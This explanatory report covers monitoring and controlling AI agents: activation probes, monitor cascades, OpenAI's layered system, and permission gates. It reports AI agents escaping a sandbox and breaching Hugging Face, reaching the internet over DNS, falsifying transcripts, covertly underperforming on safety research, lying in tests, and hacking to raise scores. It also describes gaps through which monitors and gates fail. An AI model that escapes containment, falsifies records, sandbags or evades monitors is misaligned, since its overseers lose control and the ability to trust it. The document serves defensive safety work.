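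Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire's models were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and that some researchers consider training on internal signals taboo. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold at frontier scale. Their experiments also concern ordinary training, and other researchers have defeated similar detectors through deliberate optimisation. For now, it seems reasonable to treat any probe used in training as unreliable until someone has retested it on the trained model.

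### The missing ground truth

To measure how well a detector finds strategic deception, researchers would need a large set of confirmed cases in which frontier agents deceived someone without being told to. In November 2025 Smith and colleagues argued that suitable examples didn't exist, and nobody appears to have published such a set since. In October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote that models rarely deceive spontaneously. They had assembled what they believe is the largest collection of falsehoods by language models.

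Existing tests are poor substitutes for real use. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility, and the US president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty results depend on MASK. Yoo and Skapars' trading collections come from a scenario that Smith and colleagues consider ambiguous for the same reason.

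Researchers can train a model to hold a secret belief and deny it, but they then have to confirm that it holds the belief. Asking the model won't work if it hides the belief well. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what the model does. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may give different advice, even if it never reveals the belief.

Realistic tests have so far produced few examples of deception. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Even if all 17 were strategic deception and a probe caught 16 of them, the probe's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to almost 100%.

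Real incidents could eventually provide better examples. Booth reports that in 2026 AI models hacked a company, interfered with government data and sent police a fabricated tip about a homicide, all to raise their scores on tests. These incidents show that models can do serious harm to get a high score, but not that each harmful step was an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues expect cases from ordinary use to have more possible explanations than staged ones, and so to be at least as hard to label. Researchers would also learn less from many steps in one incident than from the same number of independent cases.

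Researchers also need confirmed examples of harmless behaviour, especially to measure very low false positive rates. Suppose an operator assumes that a million ordinary steps are all harmless, but 100 of them are deceptive. A detector flags 95 of the deceptive steps and 100 harmless ones. The operator would count the 95 correct detections as false positives and calculate a false positive rate of 0.0195%, almost twice the true rate.

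## What do developers do with these signals today?

Developers already use probes in products and in training, although most of a probe's alarms will be false when the behaviour it looks for is rare. They mostly use a probe's score to decide what a slower, more accurate checker should review. In what engineers call a cascade, a probe that needs little compute scores everything, a language model reviews what the probe flags, and an investigator or a person looks at whatever remains.

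### How a cascade saves work

Take the earlier example of a million steps, 100 of them bad, and a probe with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Suppose a language model reviews each flagged step and passes on about 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. An investigator, which is another language model with more time and more records, then passes on 95% of the bad steps and 5% of the harmless ones. If a review costs 1 unit and an investigation costs 20, these invented rates give:

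| Stage | Steps examined | Bad steps passed on | Harmless steps passed on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 95 | 49,995 | Close to 0 |
| Reviewer | 50,090 | 86 | 500 | 50,090 |
| Investigator | 586 | 82 | 25 | 11,720 |
| Person | 107 | – | – | – |

At a minute each, the person needs less than two hours, against about 835 hours to check everything the probe flagged.

Without the probe, the reviewer would have to read all million steps. The total cost would be about 19 times as high, and the person would receive about 500 false alarms instead of 25. The number of bad steps found would rise only from 82 to about 86.

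This calculation assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd but harmless emails mislead both the probe and the reviewer, the reviewer might forward 10% of the harmless steps it reads instead of 1%. The person would then get about 330 alerts, and the total cost would more than double. A step that the probe misses never reaches the later stages, so developers tend to set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms there.

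### Screening what users ask for

The best-documented cascade in a product detects when people ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes for prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests are hard to detect in this area because they can closely resemble requests for help with defending a network or with ordinary programming.

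Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts raised the cost of training more than tenfold. For example, an attention probe can miss hostile tokens in a long prompt because it takes a weighted average of all the tokens' scores, with learned weights. Suppose 10 hostile tokens score 4 each, the rest score −1, and each hostile token has 50 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the weighted average is about 0.7, which looks hostile. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it falls to about −0.98 because there are so many more harmless tokens.

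Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each head instead of averaging across tokens. The version they selected for their main comparison uses the moving window described earlier, with a weighted average over 10 tokens. The new designs fixed much of the problem with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other kinds of change.

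In the cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and a language model decides the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about 1/50th of the cost. The error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. In another comparison, the cascade consulted the language model on 8% of prompts. If all prompts cost the same to review, 1/50th of the cost would cover only 2% of them, so the two results probably used different thresholds. The probe alone did about as well as the larger language models at less than 1/10,000th of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

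Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini's public services. However, Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts to get past the detector.

Anthropic has similar systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published work on its probe-based classifiers in the same month, which Kramár and colleagues cite as evidence that probes are a cheap and promising way to detect misuse and jailbreaks. An earlier method, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps a running average as the model reads:

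new average = 0.5 × score of this token + 0.5 × previous average

The text's score is the highest value the average reaches. If the average is −1, one token that scores 4 raises it only to 1.5, while ten such tokens in a row raise it almost to 4. According to Booth, Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

All of these probes take their input from inside the model, but they are meant to detect something about the user, such as a harmful request. A request for malware should trigger one even if the model is entirely honest. Agent B plans to send the private files to an outsider, but the user only asked it for a summary, so there is no harmful request for such a probe to detect. The success of these systems shows that probes can work at the scale of a large product, but it is much weaker evidence that they can detect hostile intent in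 the model itself.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI has gone further towards monitoring the agents themselves. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that in March 2026 the company was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. The model read the agents' tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

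By October, OpenAI had a larger system with four layers, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the post, explains what each layer does.

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes that look for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
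- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another looks for misaligned behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3 applies to sensitive work. It compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

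OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect previously unseen kinds of misalignment, so it also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

The random sample is more useful for estimating how much the probe misses than for catching individual bad steps. In the example above, the probe left 949,910 steps unflagged, so a 5% sample would add about 47,500 steps to the reviewer's work and nearly double it. Five of the unflagged steps are bad, and there is a 77% chance that the sample contains none of them. But if the probe missed 1,000 cases of some common form of misbehaviour, about 50 would be in the sample, and the developer would probably notice the problem as long as the reviewer recognised those cases as misbehaviour.

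OpenAI doesn't use the probes to decide what to review in two of the places it monitors most closely. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models and all internal Codex traffic skip the probes (Layer 0) and go straight to the language model. It gives "the sensitivity of the probes" as the reason, which could mean that they would raise too many alarms there or miss too much.

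For this traffic, Layer 1 runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

False alarms limit what OpenAI does with the results. According to Diario TI, the most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts from other traffic wait until working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic.

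OpenAI also does not let the monitor affect the reward. When a training sample sets off an alarm, the company neither removes the sample from training nor changes its reward, to avoid teaching the model concealment. As a result, training may continue to reward behaviour the monitor has correctly identified. The company does use the flags when it decides whether to continue or modify a training run, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026).

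It is hard to judge how well the system works. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but the October post gives no detection rates. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on Terra and Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models, though OpenAI concedes that it optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system in July and August and found gaps that could let some activity escape review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitors did not flag a subtler problem, Astra's unexplained poor work on safety research.

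### The Hugging Face incident and the replay

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that evaluation.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with the expanded system switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

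The replay comes from OpenAI, and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident and uses recorded incidents as tests, so a good result on this one may not carry over to an unfamiliar attack. A replay also can't show what agents would have done differently if they had known about the monitor, because their behaviour in it is fixed.

We also can't learn much about probes from this result, because OpenAI credits the whole system. The company had already claimed in August that its existing chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). If that is right, reading the agents' text would have been enough to warn the team, without probes.

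In a second incident, in September, a model in a training run used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no access. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. This live detection is better evidence than a replay, though the account also comes from OpenAI. By the end of October, frontier training skipped Layer 0. If it already did so in September, the probes played no part in the detection.

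Henry draws a different lesson from the July incident. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't rule out having missed more skillful attempts. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report doesn't mention activations.

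Recorded activations might have helped show where a transcript was false, since an agent can't edit them the way it can edit a file. Henry acknowledges that current tools for reading activations still struggle with long runs by large models, so this remains a hope. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its work in this direction, partly to investigate misconduct and partly because written reasoning is becoming less useful (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

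### Goodfire's probes for cheating

Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, one kind of misconduct by the model. It found a direction in the activations by comparing average activations on simple artificial code examples (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). It then searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One passage described manufacturers that design computers to be fast only during speed tests. This suggests that the direction is related to gaming a measure in general, not just to the code in the examples.

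Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. It also found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks. Its definition of reward hacking seems broad. It includes copying a remembered solution against instructions and, apparently, reasoning about hidden tests, so the models didn't necessarily break into anything in the runs counted.

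Press reports differ on the accuracy of a monitor for Kimi K3 that Goodfire presented in October 2026. They give either 93% of cases caught with 5.5% false alarms or 94% with 8.7%. The higher false-alarm rate would send 58% more harmless material to the next stage of a cascade. With either set of figures, the monitor could be very useful during training, where cheating is common, but would need a lot of help from later stages when used to detect something rare.

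Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause runs and to find broken or impossible training tasks that encourage cheating. Fixing such a task removes the reason to cheat without penalising the model for what its activations show.

### What happens when an alarm goes off

The same score can lead to quite different responses. With the inbox agent, a harness could do any of the following:

| Response | What happens to the inbox agent | Cost of a false alarm |
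|---|---|---|
| Log | It carries on, and the harness stores the score | Almost nothing |
| Review | It carries on while a model or a person reads the transcript | The reviewer's time |
| Ask for approval | The harness holds the outgoing email until the user confirms it | An interruption |
| Narrow permissions | It can still read mail but can't send any | Part of the task may fail |
| Pause | It stops until someone clears it | The whole task waits |

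At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, an operator could reasonably log every flagged step, but pausing at each one could interrupt almost every long run. One detector may therefore need several thresholds, with higher scores required for more disruptive responses. A user who has dismissed fifty false alarms may also not read the next approval request carefully.

Some systems can respond before any harm occurs. Google DeepMind's probes score the prompt before Gemini writes its answer, so a high score can trigger a safeguard in place of the answer. Apollo Research's Watcher checks agents' actions rather than their activations. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), it passes suspicious behaviour to a more powerful model, then asks a person to approve or reject the proposed action. In the inbox case, that person could stop the email.

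OpenAI's internal monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying its actions. A check at the end of a turn may come after many tool calls, so it can limit the damage from a long attack but can't prevent a quick one. A separate version for outside customers covers tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Diario TI reports that this version can pause a conversation and send alerts to business customers, but doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers only one of the company's two main programming interfaces, and it may have less context to judge from when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI to keep their data.

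Layer 0 comes closest to pre-action assessment, since its probes read the agent's activations before it acts. But a Layer 0 flag only leads to a review, and the agent can act in the meantime. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. In the July incident, that would have left more than a day to spare. But the inbox agent needs only one tool call to forward the folder, so it would have finished long before the pause.

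## Why are controls on actions usually built first?

An inbox agent with no permission to send email can't forward private files, even if a stranger's message has hijacked it and every monitor has missed the attack. Withholding that permission is an action-level control, a rule or barrier that determines whether an action can run, regardless of the agent's reasons. Most such controls come from ordinary computer security and are older than language models.

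### Four ordinary controls

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises mail has to read messages but not send them, so its operator can leave out the sending tool. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, describes what can happen when an agent has too much access. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

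Isolation restricts what the agent's programs can reach. An operator might run them in a sandbox, a closed environment that can connect only to the mail server.

With an approval step, the harness holds an action until a person confirms it. This is most useful for irreversible actions such as sending email.

A gate checks every proposed tool call against written rules and can block calls that a sandbox allows. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a limit of $100 per payment that tries to pay $500 through a service it is allowed to contact. The sandbox lets the payment through because the connection is legitimate, but the gate rejects it because the amount is over the limit.

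### How a gate decides

Uchibeke describes the gate as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, including its name, parameters and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed record of its identity, what it may do and its limits. Π is the policy, a set of written rules for that type of action. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L.

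The gate first checks that the passport is active and covers the requested type of action. It then finds the policy for that action, checks that the agent's identity has been verified to the standard the policy requires, and applies the policy's rules one by one. It denies the call at the first failure. A call that passes every check goes to a person for approval if the passport requires it, and otherwise runs.

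Suppose the inbox agent may read mail and the budget folder, may email its user, needs approval to email a saved contact, and may email nobody else. The gate would then decide as follows:

| Proposed tool call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Open today's messages | Allow |
| Read the budget file | Allow |
| Email a summary to the user | Allow |
| Email a saved contact | Escalate |
| Email the folder to an unknown address | Deny |

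Agents A and B made the same first four tool calls, and the gate would treat them the same way. It would stop Agent B at the fifth call, even if no one had worked out which agent was which.

Uchibeke requires the gate to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same decision. The rules only compare numbers and check whether items are on a list. No language model takes part, so a persuasive email can't change the outcome. A deterministic rule can still be wrong, though. If someone adds the stranger's address to the approved list by mistake, the gate will let the folder through every time.

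The gate must also fail closed, meaning it denies the call if the passport has expired or the policy is unavailable. The drawback is that an outage stops the agent from working.

The most important property against a capable attacker is non-bypassability, meaning that no tool call can run unless the gate has allowed it. The algorithm can't guarantee this by itself. Uchibeke assumes that the harness always consults the gate and that nobody has taken it over.

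*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) adds a second check at the tool, which runs a request only if it comes with a signed permit for that exact request. In one example, the gate holds an email for a person's approval, and the mail tool rejects any attempt to send it without the permit. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. But the paper also reports that permits covered 99.93% of attempts in normal operation, which by its own definition would mean that about 7 in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. The gate and the tests come from the same developer, so an independent check would be useful.

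### A test with human attackers

Uchibeke tested the gate in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The contest had five levels with different policies and produced 4,437 gate decisions in 1,151 sessions.

The easiest level allowed large transfers to any recipient, and 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). The model stopped about a quarter of the attacks by its own judgement, never requesting a transfer in 202 attempts. The gate allowed 581 of the other 586. (Seven successes came before the gate was fully connected.) At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

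The contrast is less impressive than it looks. The policy at the hardest level gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so a working gate would have rejected every transfer, including legitimate ones. Nobody bypassed the gate, but this doesn't show that a gate can separate good transfers from bad ones. Participants also chose their own level, couldn't see the policy, and mostly tried persuasion instead of attacking the software. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the gate and runs the contest. The gate's reference version doesn't yet implement escalation.

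A more informative test would let the agent make small payments to a few approved recipients. The researchers could then measure how much money attackers diverted and how many legitimate payments the gate blocked.

### The case for starting with a gate

The contest does illustrate why a gate is attractive as a first safeguard. Attackers often convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but this didn't affect the gate. A gate works the same way whether the agent is hijacked, deceptive, or honest but mistaken, so its operator doesn't have to decide which to look for.

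An operator can also test a gate against known right answers. If the rule forbids email to unknown addresses, the operator can generate thousands of requests to send such email and check that the gate denies every one. Nobody can test a deception probe as thoroughly, because researchers lack agreed examples of the state it should detect.

Controls on actions also require less access to the model. A company that rents a closed model can't read its activations, but it usually controls the agent's tools and can add checks that run before the agent uses them.

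A gate limits the damage when a detector misses an attack. In an invented example, 100 inbox agents are hijacked. A detector alone would miss 20 of them, which would then leak files, while a gate alone would let 5 of the 100 leak files through a gap in its rules. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 agent on average gets past both, but a real attacker might look for cases that defeat both.

Even the detector in this example needs a barrier, because a score of 0.8 doesn't stop an email unless the harness responds by holding it. An alarm that goes only to people may achieve nothing. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an alert from a conventional security tool on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when agents in an evaluation were scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that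 it didn't have to stop.

These arguments support having a gate before relying on a detector to prevent harm. They don't show that research on detectors should wait, or that a gate will always prevent more harm than a detector.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance mostly treats access controls as the foundation. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also list security prerequisites to consider before adopting agents, and recommend a policy decision for each action. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

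The joint guidance also recommends monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and using interpretability tools to observe the reasoning behind its decisions. It doesn't advise organisations to finish one kind of safeguard before starting the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has less guidance on agents so far. It is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project's name follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. In late October, its guidance for single agents and groups of agents was still only planned. A January draft from NIST (2026) covers predictive AI instead, and assumes that an organisation already has a standard set of ordinary security controls.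 This supports the idea that conventional security comes first, though NIST asked readers to comment on that assumption.

OWASP's guidance on agents recommends both kinds of safeguard. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), the guidance includes least privilege, authorisation of each action, short-lived permissions, behavioural monitoring and adjusting an agent's autonomy as conditions change.

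Partnership on AI starts from detection and wants monitoring to be strongest where the stakes are high, the actions are irreversible, and the agent has wide "affordances", such as the freedom to choose and combine tools. By these criteria, summarising mail is low-stakes, but access to private financial data raises the stakes, and sending messages is irreversible. An operator who removes the agent's access to that data and its tool for sending messages also reduces the need for detection. This is a reason to settle permissions first, although Partnership on AI doesn't prescribe that order.

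After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI strengthened both kinds of safeguard together. Its incident report lists the security of its research systems first, followed by monitoring of the chain of thought, model alignment and incident response. The security changes include:

- running high-risk code in virtual machines, which separate it from the computer that hosts it;
- barring high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service;
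- enforcing network limits at two independent layers, with controls to stop workloads changing those limits;
- using OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in the barriers.

Security agencies recommend starting with gates and permissions, but their guidance doesn't show that most organisations do so. Uchibeke cites an industry study in which 90% of government organisations lacked controls that tie an agent to a stated purpose. Such figures come from companies with products to sell, so they may exaggerate the problem.

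### Built last, run first

An organisation builds its safeguards in a different order from the one in which they run. An operator might add a probe years after the gate, but the probe would still run first, because it can score the prompt before the agent proposes a tool call for the gate to check.

OpenAI's system combines controls on actions with checks on the model's internal state. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company introduced stronger sandboxes alongside its activation probes, which check every token the model generates. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the monitored models use to generate their output.

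A gate adds much less overhead. Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision, not counting network time. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure includes language models that investigate alarms, but the lower overhead is another reason for smaller organisations to begin with a gate.

### Harm that a gate lets through

A gate can allow an action that is harmful in context. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also describes a scenario in which an agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which might have recorded an attack, because its permissions allow it.

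Narrower permissions would solve this case, since an update agent has no need to delete logs. They help less when each step is legitimate and only the combination is harmful. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, an agent could still move $49,000 in ten payments of $4,900. Uchibeke acknowledges that the gate checks each call separately and plans to add rules that keep running totals. Those rules would catch the split payments, but only because someone had anticipated them.

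Some harm is hard to anticipate. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. A gate that checked only whether the assistant could use the booking system would probably have let it do this.

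An agent can also leak information without a tool call. Suppose Agent B writes the budget figures into the web address of an image in its summary. If the user's mail program loads the image automatically, it sends the figures to whoever owns that address. A gate on tool calls would detect only a summary going to the user. A rule about email recipients wouldn't help either, but the operator could block outside images or isolate the program that displays the summary.

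Gates are weakest against distorted judgement. When planted praise inflates an agent's review of a paper, the gate can detect only that the agent has submitted a review. A rule could send every review to a person, but that person would then have to read the paper. Fatmi deliberately excludes the agent's intentions and reasoning from the gate's assessment, because judging them would make its decisions less predictable. State assessment could in principle help, but researchers have yet to show that a probe can detect this kind of influence.

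In other cases, the agent's work requires broad permissions. A coding agent that can't run programs or change files isn't much use, and nobody can list every safe command in advance. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate advised individuals not to give agents broad access, but many people will do so because broad access makes agents useful. An operator can reduce the danger by splitting the work, for example by letting one agent read untrusted material and another make changes, with permissions that expire after the task. The second agent can still do harm if it acts on a misleading report from the first.

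For such cases, OpenAI offers customers of its coding agent an "auto-review" mode. Before a tool call that needs extra permissions can run, another model reviews it and either asks the user to confirm it or blocks it. OpenAI says in its incident report that, in preliminary experiments, the mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run it tested. A reviewing model can judge a command that no rule covers, but it can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to persuade it to approve a harmful command. Auto-review is still an action-level control because it judges the proposed action, not the agent's internal state.

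### When the barrier itself fails

The Hugging Face incident raises a more basic doubt, because the agents got past the barriers that were supposed to contain them. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They got onto the internet through this service by exploiting flaws in it that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI had taken the service offline on 5 July after an earlier compromise. It added protections and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

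This isn't a good argument for replacing barriers with detectors. A warning would have helped only if OpenAI could stop the agents, and the company concluded that least privilege and isolation remain "as vital as ever". But it also concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. The assumption that a barrier can't be bypassed depends on its software, and an agent that can find unknown software flaws may be able to get past it.

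A probe could add protection that doesn't depend on the sandbox software. It reads activations on the computers that run the model, while the agent's commands run in the sandbox, so an agent that escapes the sandbox doesn't necessarily control the probe. But an agent that reached the model's servers could interfere with the probe too.

These objections justify earlier investment in state assessment for some organisations. A company whose agent only summarises mail would gain more from removing the agent's tool for sending mail than from building a probe. The case for early investment is much stronger for a developer that can read activations and is testing agents that could break out of a sandbox. It is also stronger wherever an agent's permitted actions could do serious, irreversible harm, because the gate is designed to allow many of them.

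An organisation that starts with a gate still has a reason to record data for a detector early, if it has access to the agent's activations. Measuring a low false positive rate requires data from many harmless agent steps, and the gate's log of proposed and denied actions would help to label them. The detector could run without affecting the agent until the operator knew how often it raised false alarms.

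### Letting a risk score tighten permissions

Once an operator has both safeguards, the probe's score can make the gate stricter. The agencies' joint guidance already recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The same could apply to a suspicious internal state. If deny is stricter than escalate, and escalate is stricter than allow, the rule is

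final decision = the stricter of (policy decision, risk decision)

Suppose a score above 0.5 means that every outgoing email needs approval, and a score above 0.9 means that the agent can't send any. The inbox agent reads the stranger's message, and the probe's score rises to 0.7. The written policy allows the agent to email a summary to its user, but at this score the harness holds the email until it is approved. The policy forbids email to unknown addresses whatever the score, so the agent can't email the stranger even if the probe misses the attack and gives a score of 0.1.

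Under this rule, if the probe fails or is deceived, the operator still has at least the protection of the written policy. A false alarm causes delay but can't permit an action that the policy forbids. The gate also remains predictable in a limited sense, because the same tool call, policy and score always produce the same decision. For the operator to reconstruct a decision later, the log would have to include the score and the version of the probe.

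A low score is not strong enough evidence to justify skipping an approval. If a policy required approval for every email to a new contact, skipping it for unflagged emails would save users a lot of work. With a probe that has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, 95% of harmless emails would go out without an interruption. But 5% of hijacked emails would go out too, and an attacker could keep rewording the planted instruction until one got through.

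It is less clear what should happen after an alarm. A strict version of the rule would not restore permissions during the same task even if the score fell, because the score can fall while the danger remains. But false alarms accumulate over long runs, so the threshold would have to be high enough that most harmless runs kept their permissions.

Shajari proposed a more flexible system in November 2026. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a fixed limit on its authority. Within that limit, the agent's permissions shrink or recover according to current evidence, which must be valid and apply to the present situation. For example, tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain valid during a crash, but they no longer show that it can trade safely. The system might then require approval for each trade or limit the agent to making recommendations, even though the agent itself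 hasn't changed. Its authority could return once conditions improved or new tests covered the crash.

In this design, a monitor's signal is evidence and doesn't by itself allow or deny anything. The inbox agent might regain permission to send email if an investigator found that the alarm was false, but a low score alone might not be enough. This would make long tasks more practical than under the strict rule, but it would require trusting the system that decides when the evidence is good enough.

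Shajari also deals with outdated approvals by giving the agent's authority a new version number whenever it changes. If the harness approves an email under version 41 and an alarm then reduces the agent's authority, creating version 42, the gate rejects the waiting email until someone authorises it again. OWASP describes a similar problem in which a purchasing agent keeps using an old authorisation after its user's spending limit has fallen.

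The evidence for this proposal comes from scripted tests of one trading system connected to a simulated broker. In those tests, authority shrank and recovered as designed, and a local gateway rejected outdated orders. Shajari doesn't claim that the approach would prevent harm in other settings. The system can respond only to changes it detects, so an inbox agent whose hijacking went unnoticed would keep all its permissions.
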